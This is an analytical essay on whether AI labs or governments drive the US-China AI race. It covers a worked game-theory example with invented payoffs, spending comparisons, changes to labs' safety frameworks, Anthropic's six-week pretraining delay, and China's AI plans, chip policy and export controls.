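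The choice to race may also depend on what each side knows about the other's beliefs. Emery-Xu et al. treat decisiveness as common knowledge in their model and suggest dropping that assumption in future work. They write that a state might cut corners if it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it does not believe so itself. So an official who thinks fast takeoff is a fantasy could still have a reason to hurry if he thought Beijing took it seriously.

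### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, a lab and a government differ only in how likely they think a fast takeoff is. The lab puts this probability, p, at 0.8, and the government puts it at 0.1.

If takeoff is fast, the leader gets 100 and the follower gets 0. If it is slow, the leader gets 60 and the follower gets 40. (In the standard model, e is 1 in the fast case and a third in the slow one.) Each player can rush or be cautious, and a government rushes by letting its labs run at full speed. A player who rushes wins 60% of the time, with a 25% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. A cautious player wins 40% of the time, with a 10% chance of disaster.

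In Version A, disaster can happen at any takeoff speed. Rushing is worth 0.75 × 0.6 × 100 = 45 in a fast takeoff and 0.75 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40) = 39 in a slow one, so its expected value is 39 + 6p, where p is the probability of a fast takeoff. Caution is worth 36 in a fast takeoff and 43.2 in a slow one, for an expected value of 43.2 − 7.2p. Rushing is better when p is above about 0.32. The lab's estimate of p is above that threshold and the government's is below it, so the lab rushes although the government would prefer caution.

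The American officials who doubted a fast takeoff in 2025 did not try to hold the labs back, although that is the most obvious way for a gap in takeoff beliefs to cause trouble as companies pull ahead. David Sacks dismissed the fast takeoff and the disaster stories together, which suggests a different version of the example.

In Version B, disaster is possible only if takeoff is fast. The payoffs in a fast takeoff stay the same, but in a slow one rushing is now worth 52 and caution 48, because neither risks disaster. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, rushing is worth 52 − 7p and caution 48 − 12p, so rushing is better for every p. The government has less to fear from losing than the lab does, since it thinks the loser will probably keep 40, but it also has less to fear from disaster.

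The lab puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.8 and rushes even though it believes this carries a 20% chance of catastrophe (0.8 × 25%). It would switch to caution only if the risk from rushing in a fast takeoff were above about 42%. The government puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.1, so it sees a 2.5% overall chance of catastrophe. No level of risk would make it prefer caution, because even if rushing in a fast takeoff were certain to end in disaster, it would value the two choices equally.

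Version C keeps the assumptions of Version B but lets all the labs in the country slow down together, by less than their lead over the foreign rival. A cautious lab no longer falls behind the country's other labs, and the foreign rival doesn't have time to overtake them, so the chance of winning stays at 60%. Caution is now worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 in a fast takeoff and 52 in a slow one, for an expected value of 52 + 2p, which is 9p more than rushing.

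| | Rushing | Caution | Lab, p = 0.8 | Government, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: disaster possible in any takeoff | 39 + 6p | 43.2 − 7.2p | Rushes, 43.8 to 37.4 | Prefers caution, 42.5 to 39.6 |
| B: disaster only in a fast takeoff | 52 − 7p | 48 − 12p | Rushes, 46.4 to 38.4 | Rushes, 51.3 to 46.8 |
| C: as B, with a joint slowdown | 52 − 7p | 52 + 2p | Gains 7.2 from the slowdown | Gains 0.9 from the slowdown |

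The joint slowdown is worth 7.2 to the lab, but the lab can't bring it about alone. If it slows by itself, it is back in Version B with a 40% chance of winning, and it loses 8 points. It needs something that also binds its competitors, and the government is the obvious place to ask. Amodei and others began doing roughly this in public in 2026. A lab can therefore race as fast as it can while sincerely asking for someone to slow everybody down.

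The government has little reason to push for the slowdown, because it gains only 0.9 points. If delayed products and lost growth took 2 points off each side's payoff, the lab would still come out 5.2 ahead, but the government would be 1.1 worse off and would refuse. The lab's case for slowing down also depends on the national lead being longer than the slowdown. Otherwise the foreign rival catches up, the chance of winning falls, and rushing becomes the lab's better choice again. Estimates put the American lead at months rather than years.

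### What the example leaves out

Version A assumes that the cautious side can lower the risk of disaster from 25% to 10% on its own, which Tan's model shows is a weakness. If a reckless rival would keep the risk at 25% anyway, caution would be worth 36 − 6p and rushing 39 + 6p, so the sceptical government would rush too. The real situation is presumably somewhere in between, since a lab's care protects people from its own AI but not from anyone else's.

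The payoffs do not include profit. A lab that comes second in a slow takeoff may lose its customers and go bankrupt, while its government still collects taxes from the lab that came first. So at any value of p, the lab has a reason to rush that its government does not share. Profit could also motivate a request for a joint slowdown. As Fudenberg and Koh note, critics have warned that government intervention in the pace of AI might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

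This analysis also leaves out elections. Voters would notice if a Chinese company released the best model in the world, but they wouldn't see a disaster that a slowdown had prevented. A politician who privately put p at 0.8 might therefore still turn the lab down.

Espionage could make winning the race less valuable. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spies could make any lead in AI short-lived, and James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure to a first strike. If the payoffs from a fast takeoff were therefore also 60 and 40, caution would be the better choice in Version A whatever the value of p. But theft would also shrink the national lead, without which a joint slowdown wouldn't be possible.

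Either the lab or the government may be wrong about p, the chance of a fast takeoff. The lab's estimate of 0.8 isn't more accurate than the government's 0.1 just because the lab's staff work on AI. In Version A, following the government's advice loses about 6.4 points if the true chance is 0.8, while following the lab's loses about 2.9 if it is 0.1. The first loss is larger under these made-up payoffs, but a worse disaster could reverse the order, because rushing carries a greater risk of disaster. Both could also be wrong about whether the foreign rival is rushing at all.

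## What sets the pace in the United States

Private companies pay for nearly all of the American effort to build more capable AI. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). By comparison, American defence spending this fiscal year is about $1 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from larger companies, using money from customers and investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November, the largest on record (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

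The federal government spends much less. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them. If agencies order everything the contracts allow, the total will reach $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it for the Defense Department.

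The Pentagon wants to spend more on AI. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025). For fiscal 2027 it wants $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres (DefenseScoop, *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

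The table converts these sums into days of spending by the five companies, which comes to about $2.3 billion a day.

| Sum | Amount | Days of the five companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI contracts, committed so far | $7.2 billion | 3 |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 6 |
| Pentagon request for the AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | 13 |
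| Anthropic's share sale | $81 billion | 36 |
| Federal AI contracts, maximum value | $91.8 billion | 40 |

The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and a search for "AI" in contract descriptions will miss secret work and ordinary cloud services. But even if only half of the private money went to AI and the true federal figure were five times what Denford and colleagues found, the companies would still be spending more than 25 times as much per year as the federal government.

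*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders all raised their forecasts for 2026, taking the combined total from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July. This looks like rivals matching one another, but broad growth in demand for AI or higher chip prices could also explain it. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, so construction firms and equipment makers also affect the pace.

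Shareholders and lenders could slow the pace without any new law. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of this spending.

### Whom the labs are watching

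The managers of each lab decide when to train and release a model, and they often pick dates with American rivals in mind. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. When Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside the company and put other projects aside, and GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. But OpenAI said it had been working on that model for months, and a lab can move an announcement by a few weeks much more easily than it can speed up training.

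Chinese labs can have the same effect. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts. Altman welcomed the competition and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but he had already announced it for about that date. If DeepSeek did hurry OpenAI, it was as a commercial competitor, which fits neither label.

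The labs' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models become more dangerous, also mention competitors. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

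Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the precautions might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels, listed the safeguards each one required and committed the company to pause development if it could not meet them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that otherwise the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling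 Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

All three companies have therefore left themselves room to do less if other developers do less. None of these passages names a country, but that is weaker evidence for a lab-driven race than it seems. "Another frontier AI developer" could be DeepSeek, and a company writing about product safety would naturally write about other companies' products. Still, OpenAI's exception is triggered by the release of a model, so it would not cover a secret Chinese government project, which is what people who fear a race between states worry about most.

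### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment.

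Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table shows how much of each lead six weeks would use up, taking "a few months" to mean two to four.

| Size of lead | Rival | Share of the lead that six weeks uses up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Another American lab | 69% |
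| 3 months | Another American lab | 46% |
| 4 months | Another American lab | 35% |
| 6 months | Chinese labs | 23% |
| 12 months | Chinese labs | 12% |

Amodei wrote "rarely more than", so these are the longer leads, and a typical lead would be shorter. A lab that was a month ahead would end up behind.

The country loses even less of its lead when only one lab waits, because the national lead is the lead of whichever American lab is in front. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab and OpenAI is seven months ahead. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late, its lead over China drops to six and a half months and OpenAI takes over first place. America's lead has shrunk by one month, but Anthropic has gone from a month ahead of OpenAI to two weeks behind, so it has good reason to want OpenAI to wait too.

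If every American lab waited, the country would lose the full six weeks. Goldstein puts the average interval between new models at about four months, so waiting six weeks before each one would add up to 18 weeks a year. If Chinese labs kept to their own pace, those delays would use up a six-month lead in about a year and a half and a twelve-month lead in under three years. Even a short delay therefore hurts a lab against its American rivals, but China becomes the main obstacle only when the delay is long or repeated.

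Amodei's explanations follow the same pattern. In explaining why a six-week delay was a sacrifice, he mentioned American competitors first and Chinese models in parentheses. In explaining why Anthropic would not stop, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He has an interest in both explanations, since the first makes Anthropic's delay look generous and the second justifies carrying on. But the margins are plausible and fit other estimates.

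The delay may slow the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that Anthropic has not stopped its research. While pretraining is delayed, staff can keep testing ideas with the help of existing models, then use what they learn when it starts. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

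Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on the next one. In the AI Futures Project's model, keeping this wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the longer pretraining delay. The group favours a much slower pace than Anthropic does, and its forecasts have wide margins of error, so the exact number of days matters less than the comparison.

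It is also unclear whether the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, wrote that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up little of its lead. Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that an employee would probably expose a sham, since Amodei had committed himself so publicly.

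If the delay is real, it counts slightly against the simplest version of the view that labs drive the race, in which competition keeps any lab from slowing down alone. Anthropic delayed on its own nine months after giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

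### The case that the state matters more

Three researchers at Brazilian universities reached the opposite conclusion about what drives the race. In "Pathways to Technological Hegemony", Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra compared the United States and China on five conditions: regulation, government investment, a thriving private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, they marked each condition as present or absent in each country and looked for those that were necessary or sufficient for leadership in AI. They found that government investment and military integration were decisive, while a thriving private sector was neither essential nor decisive on its own.

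Two cases can't support that conclusion. Both countries lead in AI, so almost anything they have in common will look necessary, including nuclear weapons. The comparison has no country that spent heavily and fell behind, or one that led without spending. Yes-or-no scoring also hides how much a government spends, since an amount equal to what the companies spend in three days would count the same as a full year's worth.

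The study also covers which countries lead, and it may be partly right about that, but leadership is a separate question from speed. The Pentagon paid for much of the early research on computers and the internet, and American AI companies grew out of the industry that followed. That history helps explain why the labs are in California, but not why they release a new model every four months.

Military demand for AI has so far come with more instructions than money. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on adopting AI across the government and a memorandum telling the national security agencies to speed up. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the $87.6 billion emergency budget request that followed contained no dedicated funding for the software these directives would require. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the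 military, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the argument.

Parts of the 2027 plan also rely on about $350 billion from a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Leading Republicans on the spending committees have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. The $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" depends entirely on that bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The Pentagon spent nothing on this programme in the two previous years.

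Government has a stronger influence through land and electricity. A large data centre can use as much power as a city. *America's AI Action Plan* promised to build more of them and strengthen the grid, and on the day it came out Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits. This can speed up every lab at once, because all of them are short of compute. But local officials also have to approve these projects, and a county planning board may turn one down over noise or water, for reasons unrelated to competition with China. The United States already had 4,011 data centres by March 2026, nearly eight times as many as any other country, according to one estimate that Denford and colleagues cite.

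Companies would want those permits even if China had no AI industry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the support to American expectations that frontier AI will soon bring large gains in productivity. In its account, these expectations justify the investment and shape regulation, help for the labs and infrastructure construction. On that view, officials are supporting a bet on AI that investors had already made.

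In June 2026, Goldstein noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to help with offensive cyber operations. He presumed the targets were China and Iran. This is a clear case of rivalry between states, and agencies that come to depend on Claude will want better versions of it. But the engineers are helping the NSA use an existing model, and they have no say in when Anthropic trains the next one.

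### Stopping a lab and setting its speed

The American government has shown that it can act against a lab quickly and without new legislation. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. According to Goldstein, the department cited national security concerns without defining them.

The order restricted who could use Anthropic's existing models but left the company free to train new ones. It could still have slowed Anthropic indirectly, since foreign customers help pay for compute. It also conflicted with the administration's goal of diffusion, which depends on letting other countries use American technology. If the order was meant to keep powerful models away from China, state rivalry was holding back an American company's sales.

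The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic that year for refusing to let the military use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Denford and colleagues wrote in May that this had effectively ended the federal government's work with it. But the NSA, where the engineers were, is part of the Defense Department, so the break was probably less complete than that. Anthropic went on to raise $81 billion from private investors, more than eleven times the total agencies had committed to the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted.

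Companies can hold models back too, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public.

Washington has the power to stop a lab, but the lab's pace depends on its own capabilities and its competitors. The government has restricted one lab's sales and tried to drop it as a supplier, but it is not known to have given any lab a deadline for a more capable model, as the Army gave DuPont a schedule for its reactors. The nearest thing to a government timetable would be the AI Arsenal, if Congress funded it and the Pentagon used it to train its own models. But the plans describe data centres and chips, and officials talk mostly about deploying AI.

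The remaining factor is how much freedom the government gives the labs. The Action Plan set out to limit federal and state AI regulation in the name of winning a race. Some members of Congress would probably have voted to regulate the labs if China were not competing, and to that extent the race is state-driven. It is more doubtful that competition with China explains the Trump administration's position, because the administration has also cut regulation in industries such as coal mining, where nobody claims to be racing China. The labs would probably have kept at least some of their freedom without a Chinese rival.

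## Whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI

The US and China are in a race between states only if both governments are competing. American companies set their own pace, and Washington mostly lets them. Governments could still sustain the race if Beijing were trying hard to reach AGI first, because American officials would then have a real opponent to respond to, whatever the labs' own reasons for hurrying.

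Several specialists on Chinese technology policy doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. They cite officials' writings and, more persuasively, their actions on chips and data centres.

### What the plans contain

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or AI+, is the government's main AI policy. It instructs ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The uses it lists are as specific as crop breeding and elder care. The policy sets no target for model capability and never mentions AGI.

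Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He thinks AI+ closely matches how officials saw AI six years earlier. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

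In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030, planners wrote that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the research firm Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium takes the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that making today's models bigger is the only way to reach AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

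### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI". In that sense it can cover any system that handles many kinds of task, including today's chatbots, rather than a single task such as recognising faces.

In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, traced the term "general AI" through official Chinese texts. It appeared once in the national AI plan of 2017, in a phrase about mathematical models. In 2023 it appeared in the official summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, then defined general AI as the opposite of specialised AI. It also called general AI "strong AI" and described it as reasoning the way people do, but its example was a system that combines text, images and speech and uses what it knows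 on a new task, which an ordinary chatbot can do.

The "general-purpose" reading fits the 2026 plan less well. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners listed "general-purpose large models" separately, so they probably meant something more by AGI. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which seems the best short description of the documents. "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will change everything.

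### Chips and data centres

A government could keep an AGI programme out of its published plans, so Chan also looked for things a sprint would require, such as chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, as Chan describes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies wanted the chips. An executive at one large Chinese cloud provider said getting more of the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

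Beijing limited its own labs' access to chips to help a domestic chip industry that may need a decade to catch up. A government that expected AGI in two years would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes sense if it expects a long contest and fears that Washington will cut off supplies again.

A state-led AGI programme would also need to concentrate computing power in one place, and Transformer reported no concerted move to do so. China plans a national computing network, but Chan cites Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, describing it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, many of them in inland provinces. Chan found no sign that the state was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. None of this rules out a secret project, but advanced chips are so scarce in China that the labs would probably notice if the state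 took enough of them to train a frontier model.

### What the founders want

Chinese founders talk about AGI much more openly than their government does. "Our destination is AGI," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He expects AI to develop into a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Some of this talk is good for business. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his path to AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

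So labs and government disagree in China too, but mostly about where AI is going, while in the United States they also disagree about how fast it will get there. Chan found that Chinese technology leaders don't give the very short timelines that American ones do, and a senior DeepSeek researcher spoke of AI taking over human work in the next 10 to 20 years. Chinese technology leaders also worry less about coming second. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that once a technical path is shown to work, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. In the racing models, someone who believes this has a low e, because a rival's win does them little harm.

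Many Chinese researchers also expect self-improvement to work differently. In the process Qian describes, developers first build a model that understands language and images and can predict what will happen around it, then give it a body, such as a robot. The robot acts, sees the result, and uses it to correct the model before trying again. This is far slower than AI rewriting its own code, because the robot has to wait for physical events to happen. Qian suspects the chip shortage partly explains the theory, since a lab without much compute has reason to favour a route to AGI that needs less of it.

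This may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that Chinese lab leaders were now openly discussing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post describes Chinese companies as persuaded of AGI but not yet of superintelligence, though Wu's talk doesn't fit that description.

### What each side spends

Chinese labs have far less money than their ambitions would suggest. The Guardian's *China Lags Behind the U.S. in AI Frontier* (2026) put China's investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion, about an eighth of what the five largest American spenders may invest in 2026 alone, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same things.

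The difference in chips is larger still. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international AI governance at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to rely entirely on scale when they have fewer chips and less capital. She said China's advantages are its industrial base, data from particular industries and large supply of mid-level engineers. These help more with spreading AI through the economy than with reaching AGI first.

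Chinese labs have also become good at getting more out of limited resources. One method is to store a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Another is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, often an American one. Anthropic says Chinese labs have done this on a huge scale using fake accounts. Chan told a US House committee that such campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" the labs' progress.

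### China's existing rules

American opponents of regulation often assume that China would not regulate its own companies. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, David Sacks said the order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same".

China already does more than that order did. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the state. By early 2026 the internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 registrations, according to Harvard D3, a research institute. In April 2026 the same regulator issued rules for AI that imitates a human personality to form a lasting emotional bond with users. The rules took effect on 15 July, and China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba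 were switching off the custom agents in their chatbots to comply. Users of Alibaba's Qwen lost access to their past conversations with the agents.

The Chinese government had been drafting a general AI law since 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China. National standards also cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control, according to *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse.

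These rules show that Beijing is willing to make its biggest AI companies withdraw popular products, but not that it would slow frontier research. They mostly govern what AI services do to the public, and the July rules leave out customer service bots and workplace assistants, which the diffusion policy depends on. Chinese labs also do less safety work than American ones. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published tests of whether their models help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

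### The case that China is racing

Chinese labs are close behind the American ones, and the state can use whatever they build. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months at least. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The company argues that an army could field a new capability within weeks. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build something like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Party would have had it first, whether or not it had planned for it.

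The state has also put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises the military's move to "intelligentised" warfare. In July Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

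Some analysts think AGI is already part of that strategy. Johnson (2025), in a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued that AGI is now written into China's modernisation programme, with state bodies, elite labs and companies working together. AI+ does support very large computing clusters and new kinds of model, which an AGI programme would need. CSET, at Georgetown University, has studied AGI initiatives in Wuhan, and Beijing and Chongqing have state-run AGI institutes. Supporters of AGI also have access to China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi.

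Chinese labs' actions may also matter more than the words they use. Even Qian, who doubts that Beijing is sprinting, makes this argument. In February 2026 the Chinese lab MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about the share that Anthropic reported for its own three months later. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, said its system had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither lab called this recursive self-improvement, so an American analyst searching Chinese documents for that phrase would miss both.

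A government's intentions can also change faster than anyone can build a data centre. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was glad that the Chinese government did not seem convinced about AGI. But he warned that a government that accepts an idea late has to make a greater effort to catch up, and that this could be dangerous.

This evidence gives Washington good reason to watch Chinese labs closely. It is weaker evidence about who drives the race, because a company can reach the frontier and sell to the army without the government having set the pace. DeepSeek and OpenAI both have military customers. Johnson's reading of AI+ also goes beyond its text, which sets dates for adoption but none for AGI. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it gives a false impression of a finish line, and it lists using AI at home and selling it abroad as separate fronts. Its figures may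 be right, but it has an interest in making the threat look close, because it competes with the Chinese labs and wrote the paper partly to ask for tighter export controls on them.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 more technologies, 23 of them related to AI, that companies could not export or would need permission to export. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence, vital infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It could also restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size, according to PBS News' *China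 says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

Another of Chan's indicators is whether Beijing makes its labs keep their best models to themselves, as he expected it to do if it were racing to AGI. In early 2026 it was still encouraging them to publish models for anyone to download, but the October draft gives the state a way to hold back the largest ones. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the new rules, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (roughly, "What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), a state-media commentary carried by the news site 上游新闻 (2026).

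The exceptions in China's draft export controls count against the idea that the state is racing to AGI. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A government that believed its models gave it a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let foreigners use them. The US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, which it later lifted, was stricter because it cut foreign users off completely. The Chinese draft also covers 12 solar technologies, which suggests that the ministries were partly protecting export industries. Officials call the draft routine and say it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

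Labs may also be closing their models for commercial reasons. Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, as a business would if it wanted customers to pay for them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that lab leaders they met in Shanghai in July reported no official pressure to close their models.

### Whether American policy is making the race real

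American policy has given Beijing reasons to hurry. According to Trivium China, when the Five-Year Plan came out, *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's leadership school, explained "extraordinary measures" by pointing to American and European laws that subsidise chipmaking. Kulacki (2025) came away from talks with Chinese experts in Tokyo thinking that Chinese progress was again following American restrictions (*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the October controls could be a response to Western demands for national control over key technologies.

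Talk of a race may also weaken Chinese supporters of caution. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

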